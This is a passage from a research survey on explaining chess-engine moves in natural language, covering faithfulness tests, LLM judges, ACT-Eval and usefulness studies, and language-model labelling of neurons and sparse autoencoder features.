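| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |
| C1 | lost all games | 43.2% | not tested | 2.16 |

On the same scale, the median International Master is rated 2560 and the median grandmaster 2730. The rating gaps imply that QUEEN would score about 95% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97% against GPT-5.6 Sol. That is remarkable for a much smaller model, though QUEEN has the help of a specialist chess network. General models have improved quickly, and these figures apply only to the versions tested.

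QUEEN's lead is much smaller when the whole line of play has to be sound. When its first move in a puzzle was good, its line contained a later mistake about 25% of the time, compared with 19% for Gemini and 21% for Sol. In ordinary positions, the figures were 31% for QUEEN and 29% for each of the other two. QUEEN seems better at finding a good move than at showing why it works, though the lines may differ in length, and a longer line has more room for errors.

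The gap in conceptual scores is bigger. QUEEN averaged 2.76 on the judge's scale, where a 2 means that most of the concepts are wrong and a 3 means that the text is generally right but contains serious errors. In the paper's example, QUEEN writes that a black knight on f8 "is still on its starting square", but no knight starts there. Sol, which plays more than 600 points worse, scored 3.61. Sol was judging its own texts, and LLM judges have other weaknesses, but Sol also rated Gemini and Luna above QUEEN.

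The training method probably explains much of this. Stockfish can reject a bad move, but nothing in the procedure checks whether a move called a fork attacks two pieces. The instructions for merging also forbid Qwen3.8-27B from correcting the analyses or adding chess knowledge. As Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge, a misused concept can therefore survive from one round to the next while the moves keep improving.

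They describe the remaining gap in strength between QUEEN and Leela as a form of verbalization debt. This stretches the term, because QUEEN receives activations rather than text. If QUEEN plays worse than Leela, it has lost something despite access to every layer.

### Whose reasons these are

QUEEN's analysis may not explain the move Leela would play. Bhaskar and colleagues checked for copying in 1,000 positions, each with at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN chose Leela's top-ranked move in 46.2% of them, another of Leela's top five in 39.1%, and a move outside the top five in 14.7%.

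QUEEN disagrees with Leela in 53.8% of the positions, so it is not an exact copy. But an imperfect copy would also disagree often when several moves are almost equally good, because a small error is enough to change their order. QUEEN matches Leela's top move in the other 46.2% of positions, while random choice among five moves would match it only about 20% of the time, so QUEEN's choices still follow Leela's fairly closely.

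QUEEN's text can't explain Leela's move when the two disagree, and even when they agree, the text may not give Leela's reasons. The paper includes analyses of one position by QUEEN and by the version that started from templates. Both use Leela's activations and recommend moving the white queen to c2. QUEEN follows this with a rook move to the d-file, while the other version praises the queen move partly because it avoids committing the rook to the d-file too early. One example proves little, but the two analyses conflict over when to move the rook, and this difference comes from their training texts, since both use the same engine.

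The text may not give QUEEN's own reasons either. When Qwen3.8-27B merges three explanations, its instructions specify the best move, the one with the lowest evaluation for the opponent, and forbid it to choose another. The resulting training texts are arguably faithful, because comparing the three positions did determine the move. But the trained QUEEN writes its analysis without examining those positions one by one, so it may describe a comparison it never made. It also states the best move early and gives most of its reasons afterwards.

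LLAMIA explains moves that people made in their own games, and its prompt can include the player's rating and remaining time. It uses activations from the Lc0 engine to describe the player's likely intentions, as a good commentator does. Its text doesn't explain why Lc0 would play a move, and Lc0 might have rejected the one being explained.

None of the many further experiments in the two papers' appendices tests whether the prose describes the computation behind a move. The closest is an example from LLAMIA in which the language model's attention to the 32 embeddings depends on the rating in the prompt. With a rating of 2000, the model attends mainly to a mating pattern, and with 1100 its attention spreads to the material on the board. This shows that the prompt affects how the language model reads Lc0's state, but it doesn't show which part of that state made Lc0 prefer a move.

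### Changing the engine to test the explanation

A direct test would be to change a concept inside the engine and see whether the explanation changes too. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), which is about explanations of language models' activations, argues that such an intervention gives direct evidence about faithfulness because it can confirm or refute the explanation's claims.

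In the invented position, suppose QUEEN recommends moving the bishop to e4 because it attacks the knight and threatens mate on d8. Researchers could replace Leela's activations for h7 with those from the altered position, where Black's pawn is on g6 and there is no mate. They could then measure the probability of the bishop move and have QUEEN write its explanation again.

| | The text no longer mentions the mate | The text still mentions the mate |
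|---|---|---|
| The bishop move becomes much less likely | Evidence that the explanation is faithful | The text does not follow what the choice depends on |
| The bishop move stays about as likely | The text reports something that the network represents but did not need for this choice | The change may have missed the concept, or the text is repeating a stock phrase |

The researchers would have to decide whether they were testing an explanation of Leela's move or of QUEEN's. They would measure Leela's policy in the first case and the probability that QUEEN recommends the move in the second. An intervention might affect one of these measures much more than the other.

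QUEEN is a good subject because its language model gets information about the position only from Leela. LLAMIA's language model also receives the position as text, so it could find the mate there and mention it regardless of what the embeddings contained. But QUEEN reads every layer of Leela, so its language model would receive contradictory information if researchers changed only the eighth layer. The later layers would reflect the change, while the earlier ones would still describe the original position. LLAMIA avoids this problem because it reads a single late layer.

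The intervention could also make QUEEN misread the board. If QUEEN stopped mentioning the mate because it now took the pawn to be on g6, the result would show only that it reads piece positions from Leela. Researchers could check for this by asking the altered system which piece is on g7, provided that QUEEN still reliably answers the kind of board questions it was trained on earlier. A correct answer, together with an explanation that no longer mentions the mate, would suggest that the intervention had removed information about the threat without changing the piece positions.

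One position would not be enough, and checking thousands of explanations by hand would be slow. *NeuroFaith* (2025), which tests language models' explanations of their own answers, shows how the checking could be automated. A second language model extracts the concepts mentioned in an explanation. The method then uses concept vectors to assess each concept's role inside the model that gave the answer, and produces a faithfulness score between 0 and 1. For chess, the concepts could include king safety, a pin or a mating threat, with vectors taken from Leela's activations. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions* (2026) already runs tests of this general kind on chess explanations, applying behavioural and token-level tests to the reasoning of language models.

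The test also needs a comparison with random changes of the same size, because almost any change to the activations might alter the wording. A specific change would count in QUEEN's favour. With the mating threat removed, its text should stop mentioning d8 and h7 but still say that the bishop attacks the knight.

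## Testing whether an explanation is true, complete, useful and faithful

An explanation of an engine's move can be true of the board, cover the most important ideas, help a player, and correctly describe what made the engine choose the move, but it can also do only some of these things. In the invented position where White's bishop goes to e4, "attacks the knight" is true but leaves out the threatened mate on d8. "If Black pushes the g-pawn, take the knight" would help someone playing White but gives no reason for the bishop move. A comment that mentions both threats may still be wrong about the engine, whose network could have preferred the move for another reason.

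Most evaluations test only some of these properties. Bhaskar and colleagues, for example, want an explanation to recommend a near-optimal move, support it with sound lines of play and be coherent. An explanation could meet all three criteria without describing how the system chose its move.

### Similarity to human comments

Early projects compared generated comments with human ones, often using BLEU, a measure from machine translation. BLEU measures the share of words and short word sequences in the generated text that also occur in the human text. The usual version combines the shares for sequences of one to four words and lowers the score if the generated text is shorter than the human text.

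Suppose an annotator wrote "attacks the knight and threatens mate on d8". If a model writes "attacks the knight and threatens mate on h8", seven of its eight words match, even though White cannot give mate on h8. If it writes "next comes a rook check that the king cannot escape", only one of its ten words ("the") matches, even though this comment is true and gives the more important reason.

In *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, Kim, Goh and colleagues compared measures of similarity to human comments with the ratings from their study of five chess players. Single-word BLEU, which measures word overlap, had a correlation of only 0.17 with correctness. Its correlations with completeness and fluency were −0.25 and −0.36, so comments that resembled the human ones tended to be rated slightly less complete and less fluent.

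This is probably due in large part to the human comments, which averaged about 16 words and scored only 0.30 out of 1 for completeness. A longer comment that covers more of the position contains more words that the annotator didn't use. High overlap can show that a model has learned to imitate annotators, but not that its comments are good.

### Language models as judges

Kim and colleagues proposed replacing BLEU with GCC-Eval, in which a language model rates a comment for relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The model also receives an engine's analysis when it rates relevance and completeness, because it may not assess the position well enough by itself.

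The judge reasons about the comment and then gives a score from 1 to 5. GCC-Eval uses the probability that the judge assigned to each possible score:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{s=1}^{5} s \cdot p(s)$$

If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.1 to a score of 3, 0.5 to a 4 and 0.4 to a 5, the weighted average is 0.3 + 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.3. Averaging this way allows finer distinctions than whole-number scores.

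GCC-Eval's scores correlated with the players' ratings at 0.40 to 0.56, much better than BLEU's did. But it doesn't score correctness, the property the players agreed on most. Their agreement was 0.54 for correctness and 0.18 to 0.24 for the other four properties, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

The omission matters because a judge can easily mistake fluent text for relevant text. The players found GPT-4o's unaided comments slightly less relevant than the annotators' (0.49 compared with 0.52) and correct much less often. When Kim and colleagues applied GCC-Eval to the same kinds of comments, it scored GPT-4o's at 0.79 for relevance and the annotators' at 0.51.

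Hebbar and colleagues found that GCC-Eval gave one fluent comment 4.9 out of 5, although two of the comment's three main factual claims were false and it mentioned none of the ideas an expert considered important. To find out how common this was, they examined the 264 comments, from a set of 500, in which at least half of the checkable statements were false. GCC-Eval still gave 39.8% of these at least 4 out of 5 for relevance, and 25.0% a similarly high score for completeness.

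Access to the engine's analysis did not prevent these errors. A judge that is given "+85 centipawns" still has to work out whether a bishop attacks a knight, and it may be no better at this than the model that wrote the comment. The scores that GPT-5.6 Sol gave QUEEN's prose may be unreliable for the same reason.

### Checking each claim with chess tools

Hebbar and colleagues published an alternative, ACT-Eval, in August 2026. It splits a comment into small claims and gives the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, programs that can check them. The judge works in three stages.

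First, a language model splits the comment into claims about the position, and each claim into sub-claims. Every claim includes the moves that lead to the position it describes, so the judge can check it without the rest of the comment. For example, "After that, White can take on g6" becomes "after the knight takes on d7 and Black's other knight goes to h5, White can take on g6".

Second, the judge checks the sub-claims using at least one of more than 15 tools. These can find the piece on a given square, list the squares it attacks, play out a line of moves or ask Stockfish for an evaluation. A claim counts as correct only if all of its sub-claims are. The judge also has to check any cause-and-effect link in the comment. ACT-Eval leaves out claims that the tools can't check, such as "White has the initiative".

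One of the paper's examples is the claim that moving the queen to e4 centralises it, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares an invasion along the e-file:

| Sub-claim | What the tools found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The queen moves to the centre | It went from b1 to e4 | True |
| It attacks the bishop on b4 | b4 is not among the squares it attacks | False |
| It can invade along the e-file | A pawn on e5 blocks the file | False |

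The claim as a whole is therefore false, although it sounds like ordinary commentary.

Third, the judge takes a list of ideas from an expert's annotation of the same move and counts how many the comment covers. The annotations come from a chess textbook and from a study of the 2026 Candidates Tournament. They are available for 125 of the 325 test positions, so ACT-Eval measures completeness only on those.

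Hebbar and colleagues asked six models to explain moves to an intermediate player. Four of them did so both with and without access to chess tools:

| Model | Sub-claims wrong: without tools | With tools | Expert ideas covered: without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
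| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |

Tools reduced every model's errors, but their effect on completeness varied. With tools, GPT-5.4 could verify more facts and made less than half as many errors, but it was no better at choosing the important facts and covered no more of the experts' ideas.

The remaining errors still affect many claims, because one false sub-claim makes the whole claim false. If a comment contains ten claims with three sub-claims each, and three sub-claims are false, then 90% of the claims are correct when the errors are all in one claim, but only 70% when they are in three different claims. Even with tools, GPT-5.4 got only 59.4% of its claims entirely right, compared with 53.9% without them.

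ACT-Eval also tests whether a comment recognises a bad move. Of 265 moves that were clearly good or clearly bad, 41 were bad. A comment that never criticises anything would be right about 84.5% of them, so the researchers used a measure called F1, which depends on how many bad moves a model catches and how many false alarms it raises:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{bad moves caught}}{\text{moves called bad} + \text{bad moves}}$$

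Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad and was right about five of them, for an F1 of 12.5%. Choosing 39 moves at random would have caught about six bad moves. With tools, it called 43 moves bad and caught all 41 bad moves, for an F1 of 97.6%. Hebbar and colleagues point out that this mainly shows the model can report Stockfish's evaluations, not that it evaluates chess positions better.

A comment can be accurate but incomplete. In one test position, Black's queen gives check on h4 and White's king must move to g1. Black then sacrifices a rook on g2 with check, which opens the diagonal from Black's queen to White's queen on e7. One comment correctly called the queen check the strongest move and described an attack on the exposed king. Its statements were defensible, but it mentioned neither the forced king move nor the rook sacrifice, so it scored 0 for completeness.

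The completeness score depends on one expert's choice of ideas, so a comment gets no credit for developing a different but equally sound plan. The score also doesn't penalize irrelevant remarks. The judge was stricter than two players who did the same matching. In a sample of comments, it marked 33% of the ideas as covered, while the players marked 41% and 47%, so the best model's 60.9% may be too low.

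The judge also makes mistakes when checking facts. Four players rated between 1800 and 2200 on Lichess reviewed 50 of its verdicts. They agreed with it 83% to 94% of the time when it had rejected a claim, but only 14% to 57% when it had accepted one. The judge had accepted only about 15 of the claims, and a player's rating of "mostly correct" counted as disagreement. Still, the result suggests that the true error rates are higher than the table shows.

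A judge can still misread correct tool output. One comment said that White could not prevent a knight from reaching b4. The judge tried several White replies and found that the knight could still get there after each one, but it rejected the claim even though this evidence supported it. When Hebbar and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the ranking of the models stayed the same, but GPT-5.4's error rate rose from 9.5% to 12.8% and Gemini's own fell from 7.5% to 3.2%.

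ACT-Eval gives much better evidence of whether an explanation is true than a general score from an LLM judge, especially when ACT-Eval finds an error. The models it tested are from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

### Whether a player can use the explanation

Cui and colleagues tested usefulness directly in July 2026 by giving a player a written description of an engine's strategy for a chess puzzle and measuring how well the player then played.

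The strategy is a tree. On the solver's turns, it contains only the engine's best move. On the opponent's turns, it branches to the three replies that the engine ranks highest. For a puzzle of three half-moves, the tree has one first move, three replies and one answer to each reply. A language model then describes the tree in a short text.

Testing the text against the opponent's best reply alone could make it look better than it is, because the text might cover only that reply and give the player no guidance on the others. Cui and colleagues therefore try up to three replies at each of the opponent's turns. The player answers each one, Stockfish evaluates the resulting positions, and the puzzle continues from the position that is worst for the player. This procedure doesn't find the worst possible result, since it tries only three replies, but it exposes many gaps in the text.

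The player's score is their win probability when the puzzle ends, calculated from Stockfish's centipawn evaluation using the Lichess formula. An equal position scores 0.50, an advantage of 200 centipawns scores 0.68 and a disadvantage of 200 scores 0.32.

In the main experiment, two language models from OpenAI, o3 and the weaker gpt-oss-120b, played 100 Lichess puzzles with different kinds of help. The model o3 wrote the descriptions in this table:

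| What the player received | Score of o3 | Score of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| The position only | 0.622 | 0.195 |
| A description based on concepts | 0.648 | 0.475 |
| A description based on the tree | 0.813 | 0.580 |
| The tree itself | 0.851 | 0.602 |
| Stockfish's own play, for comparison | 0.877 | 0.877 |

With the description of the tree, o3 closed about three quarters of the gap between its unaided score and Stockfish's. The raw tree helped slightly more, which Cui and colleagues take as a sign that putting a strategy into words loses something. But when o3 criticised and rewrote its own descriptions, its score rose to 0.851, the same as with the raw tree.

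Concepts alone helped o3 very little, which shows that a player may know a puzzle's theme and still not find the moves. The concepts were themes such as "fork" from the puzzle database, so this result doesn't show how useful concepts extracted from an engine's network would be.

The weaker model improved from 0.195 to 0.475 with concepts, at least partly for a different reason. Cui and colleagues read the descriptions and found that o3, which wrote them, had added specific moves of its own, so some of the benefit came from o3's chess knowledge. An explanation can therefore be useful even if the engine didn't supply the information that makes it useful.

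The researchers also tested the descriptions on 30 university students, using 30 puzzles from a children's chess book. Each student solved ten puzzles unaided, ten with the book's explanation and ten with a description that o3 had written from the tree:

| Explanation | Against the main line | Against the worst of up to three replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| From the book | 0.573 | 0.531 |
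| By o3 | 0.604 | 0.513 |
| Best possible score | 0.722 | 0.722 |

The students scored higher with o3's text than with the book's when the opponent followed the main line, and lower when the opponent could depart from it. Cui and colleagues suggest that o3 captured the main line well but was less successful at conveying what to do elsewhere. The differences were only 0.03 and 0.02 respectively, while the students' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so either could be due to chance. The improvement over no explanation is much clearer.

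When o3 played the same puzzles, it did better with its own text in both conditions. Replacing human players with language models makes such tests cheaper, but the models may do better with a different kind of explanation. The benefit also depends on how well the player knows the game. In xiangqi (Chinese chess), o3 scored only 0.453 with the raw tree, although a perfect player would have scored 0.651. It apparently used the tree as a hint instead of simply following it.

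A useful explanation can contain a false statement. In one puzzle from the student study, White's queen captures a knight on d5, Black's queen recaptures, and White regains the queen with a knight fork. The text by o3 gave these moves correctly but called the captured knight a pawn. A student who followed it would win, even though ACT-Eval would mark the statement about the pawn as false.

The test also measures how well someone plays a puzzle with the answer in front of them, rather than what they learn from it. A bare list of the right moves scores very well, as the raw tree's result shows, but it might not help with the next puzzle. Schut and colleagues' study of grandmasters came closer to measuring learning because it tested them on new positions.

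### Predicting choices in altered positions

A correct explanation of one choice should help predict others. If the engine moved its bishop to e4 mainly because of the mating threat, it should rate the move lower when a black pawn on g6 prevents the mate. In a counterfactual test of faithfulness, someone uses the explanation to predict what the system will do with an altered input. Researchers then run the system on that input to check the prediction.

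*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the system's behaviour on other inputs. Precision is high when the reader's predictions match the system's behaviour. Generality is high when the explanation allows predictions for a wide range of inputs. The explanation "The bishop belongs on e4 in exactly this position" can't mislead anyone about other positions, but its generality is low because it doesn't allow any predictions about them.

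A reader might predict correctly without learning anything from the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has the reader predict twice, first with only the original input, the system's answer and the altered input, and then with the explanation as well. The difference in accuracy measures what the explanation adds.

The reader can be a person or a language model, and the choice may affect the result. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both. It treats simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which a person or an LLM judge must make the predictions. A faithful explanation can fail such a test if the reader doesn't understand it.

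As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on explanations of a chess or Go engine's moves. Kim and colleagues mention counterfactual simulatability as a possible way to measure how much students learn from comments, but didn't try it. Two other projects from 2026 come fairly close to such a test.

### Two related tests in chess

In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions*, Parfenova examined language models that explain their own moves. She removed the move names from each explanation and asked another model to identify the move. An explanation that identifies what is special about a move should help a reader find that move.

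Explanations with the move names masked helped Llama 3.3 very little. On 50 endgame puzzles, it identified the chosen move 4.7% of the time from the position alone, 7.3% with the masked explanation, and 68.0% when the explanation still named the moves. Most of the information about the choice was therefore in the name of the move. However, Llama is a weak chess player, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered its own moves from masked explanations in 38% to 40% of cases on the full set of 200 puzzles.

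Parfenova also found that irrelevant explanations can mislead a reader. Qwen2.5 ranked the correct move among its top three in 42% of puzzles when given only the position, but in only 26% when also given a brief explanation from a different puzzle. Counterfactual tests should therefore include explanations from other positions as a control, since any chess text may change a reader's predictions.

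In a smaller experiment, she moved one king or pawn in each of 25 puzzles. The model chose a different move in 96% of the altered positions, and most of the wording of its explanations changed too. This shows that its choices and explanations respond to the board, but not that the original explanation would have helped anyone predict the new move.

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, use Stockfish and more recent language models to study pairs of moves where one keeps a modest advantage and the other loses it. Stockfish plays several continuations from each move, which produces a set of good positions and a set of bad ones. A language model sees four of each and must write a short program that is true of the good positions and false of the bad ones. The program might check whether a player's pieces attack the squares around the enemy king.

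The test then applies this program to eight new good positions, eight new bad ones, and eight reached by playing the good move but later making a mistake that loses the advantage. The last eight closely resemble the good ones. In one example, "Black has a pawn on d6" distinguished the good positions from the ordinary bad ones, but it was also true after the later mistake, so it couldn't explain why the good positions were good.

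The score is the lowest of the three groups' accuracies:

| Model | Asked directly | With a search for general features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.062 | 0.205 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.049 | 0.291 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.031 | 0.296 |

When asked directly, these models often relied on details such as the exact squares of the two queens. The second column shows the results of Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp. A language model proposes features, and the method keeps those that occur more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. It then chooses the features that best fit the move in question. Comments that Fable 5 wrote using the concept-guided method of Kim and colleagues scored only 0.051 after translation into programs.

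The scores are hard to interpret on their own. A program that answered at random would average about 0.35, higher than any model in the table, because it would get roughly half of each group right. A fixed feature often gets one whole group wrong and scores zero. The low scores therefore don't mean that the features are less informative than random guesses.

Some evidence suggests that the measure tracks something useful. Sets of features with higher scores agreed more often with Stockfish about which continuation was better. Fifteen titled players preferred the explanation with the higher score in 60.8% of their choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 49.8% to 71.5%, so this is weak support.

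Like a counterfactual test, Press and Golubev's test uses positions that a language model hasn't seen and an engine to determine the right answers. But the positions arise after the move, and the test doesn't require predicting what Stockfish would have chosen in a different starting position. A feature may also do well because it describes good chess in general. Press and Golubev say they don't measure whether an explanation reproduces the engine's internal reasoning.

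### A counterfactual test for an engine

A full test would be fairly easy to run, because an engine can quickly choose moves in thousands of altered positions. The invented position shows how the test could work.

Suppose researchers make 20 altered versions of the position. Ten contain a change that should not affect either threat. The other ten remove the mating threat but leave the bishop able to attack the knight, for example by putting Black's pawn on g6. For each version, a reader predicts whether the engine will still move its bishop to e4. Without an explanation, the reader assumes it will in all 20.

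The researchers compare two explanations. One is "the bishop attacks the knight", which gives the reader no reason to expect a different move in any of the 20 positions. The other is "the bishop takes away the king's escape square, so Black has no time to save the knight". It leads the reader to expect a different move in the ten positions without the mating threat. The invented results for two engines, A and B, are:

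| | Engine A | Engine B |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the bishop move after an irrelevant change | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Plays it without the mating threat | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Correct predictions with no explanation | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct predictions with "attacks the knight" | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Correct predictions with the mate explanation | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

For engine A, the mate explanation raises the reader's accuracy from 55% to 85%. The explanation "attacks the knight" does not improve accuracy, although it is true in all of these positions.

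The reader's chess ability could distort this result. A strong player might already realise that the bishop move loses its point when there is no mate. That player would make 17 correct predictions with or without the explanation, so even a faithful explanation would appear worthless. The most informative positions are therefore those where the engine does something that ordinary chess knowledge wouldn't suggest. For example, Lin and colleagues found a position in which a pawn on g2 made Lc0 hesitate over a checkmate. An explanation that let a reader predict that effect would very probably contain real information about the network.

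Even then, a correct prediction concerns the engine's behaviour. Testing a claim about the computation behind it would still require interventions on the activations.

Engine B chooses the same move as engine A in the original position, but it usually still chooses that move when there is no mating threat. With the mate explanation, the reader's accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. Every statement in that explanation is still true of the original position. A strong annotator would include the mating threat, and a student who read about it would know how to win the knight. The explanation would pass the tests for truth, completeness and usefulness, but it would not describe why engine B chose the move.

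## Language models that label neurons and features

Researchers studying a network want to know what each of its parts responds to and does. A large network has far too many parts for people to describe by hand, so since 2023 researchers have had language models write the descriptions. Most of the networks studied this way are themselves language models, so their inputs are text instead of board positions.

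### GPT-4 describes GPT-2

A neuron is a unit in a network that produces one number, its activation, for each input token. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write a label, or short description, for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

A program first runs GPT-2 on many pieces of text and finds those where a neuron is most active. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), the program searches 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, and GPT-4 sees the top five with the neuron's activation on every token. GPT-4 then writes a label such as "days of the week". To test the label, researchers give it to GPT-4 with new excerpts but no activations, and GPT-4 predicts how active the neuron will be on each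 token. In this test, called simulation scoring, the label's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

In an invented example, the new text has five tokens:

| | We | meet | on | Wednesday | morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation, a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Predicted from "days of the week", p | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(p_t - \bar{p})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_t (p_t - \bar{p})^2}}$$

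The averages are 2 and 3. The numerator is 55 and the two sums in the denominator are 46 and 80, so the score is 55/√(46 × 80) = 55/√3680, or about 0.91. With the label "words about meetings", GPT-4 might predict 10 for "meet" and 0 for everything else, and the score would be −0.33.

Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, explain. It replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 is running and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. It then does the same with the neuron's average activation:

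$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change when using the predictions}}{\text{change when using the average}}$$

If the predictions change the output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.10, the score is 0.8. This test takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

Most of the labels scored poorly. In a summary of the work, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons, less than 1% of the total, had labels scoring at least 0.8. It also said that most of these neurons were not very interesting. The average score in the tenth layer was 0.147, and scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

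The labels looked better to people than they did in automated scoring. Five members of Lee and colleagues' own team rated GPT-4's labels for neurons that had already scored fairly well, at an average of about 4.4 out of 5. When the team rescored labels for neurons selected in the same way, with GPT-3.5 making the predictions, the average correlation was only 0.23. A stronger model might have predicted better, but a person looking at a neuron's activations can also easily be convinced by a label that predicts little.

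### From neurons to sparse features

Many neurons have no good short label because they respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts, with activations of (1, 0) for chess, (0, 1) for cookery and (0.7, 0.7) for weather. The first neuron is active for both chess and weather, so neither word alone describes it. The network can still distinguish the concepts as long as chess and cookery rarely occur together, because that combination would look like weather.

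Bills and colleagues found evidence that the neurons themselves were part of the problem. They searched the tenth layer for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that were easy to label. These scored 0.718 on average, far above the average for the layer's neurons, although the search selected them for high scores.

A sparse autoencoder finds such directions without using labels. It is a small network that takes a layer's activations x, converts them into a much longer list of numbers z, and reconstructs x from that list:

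$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(\mathbf{x} W_{\text{enc}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{z} W_{\text{dec}} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in z is the activation of one feature. Training makes the reconstruction accurate, while the function σ keeps most features at zero. In the example, the autoencoder could reconstruct (0.7, 0.7) from chess and cookery together or from weather alone. Sparsity favours weather alone, so each feature is more likely to correspond to one concept.

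OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* describes an autoencoder with 16 million features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) adapted the labelling procedure to this scale in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. For each feature, the open model Llama 3.1 70B receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, with the tokens that activate the feature marked, and writes a label. The researchers estimated the cost at $200 per million features. The labels scored significantly higher than labels for neurons, even when the researchers counted only the most active neurons on each token.

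### Cheaper ways to score a label

Simulation takes a lot of compute because a model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues instead treat the label as a classifier that should separate texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. EleutherAI, the research group behind the project, gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

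In detection scoring, a language model receives the label and several excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right places. A label that names the right word but leaves out its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Embedding scoring, which takes even less compute, converts labels and excerpts into lists of numbers and measures their similarity.

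| Method | Cost per 100,000 features | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | $3,600 to $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | about $50 | 0.32 |

The first three costs are estimates for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The human ratings covered only 81 features, so the small differences between simulation, fuzzing and detection mean little. Fuzzing and detection seem to agree with the human ratings about as well as simulation does, while embedding agrees much less.

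*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. In Paulo and colleagues' version of the tests, half the excerpts activate the feature, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. The typical label is therefore informative but still leads to many mistakes.

The difficulty of the test also depends on the excerpts. For a feature about legal contracts, a text about gardening is easy to reject, but a text about insurance policies is harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore includes texts that activate a similar feature but not the one under test. It also has two models from different companies write labels and test each other's, so no model scores its own labels.

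### Labels under stricter tests

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 labels that had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write texts that matched each label, and searched a large collection for other texts that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the texts that matched its label, and only 50% of the texts that activated it matched the label. Among these 300, labels with higher simulation scores did not do better on these tests.

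One neuron had the label "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence that mentioned no day.

Simulation scoring misses such errors because it uses only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is labeled "the years 2000 and 2001". The test reveals the error only if "2001" appears in one of the five random excerpts. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance of that is about 0.05%. In the earlier five-token example, the label "days of the week" would still score 0.91 if the neuron responded only to "Wednesday".

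The researchers then used causal interventions to test whether the neurons affected GPT-2's answers. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should continue with 2024. If certain neurons carry the year, replacing their activations with those from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The team tested this on neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. Choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it worked better. Choosing neurons whose activations followed the concept worked much better in every case.

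That last result counts against the labels because better choices were available. But Huang and colleagues found no task where changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted, so even a perfect label for one neuron would probably have failed this test. Their results therefore apply less directly to sparse features.

Even for sparse features, the choice of examples can distort a label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from a feature's most active texts are specific but miss many of its weaker activations. Labels written from texts across the whole range of activation cover more but can become too vague to be useful. The 2025 study of features across languages found the same problem with the most active texts, which often came from only one or a few languages.

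Vague wording makes all these tests harder to interpret. More than 30% of the GPT-2 labels contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead, as Press and Golubev do for chess moves.

### What a feature does to the output

A label based on the texts that activate a feature describes its trigger but not its effect. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might lead the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences, and the label "full stops" would fit either case.

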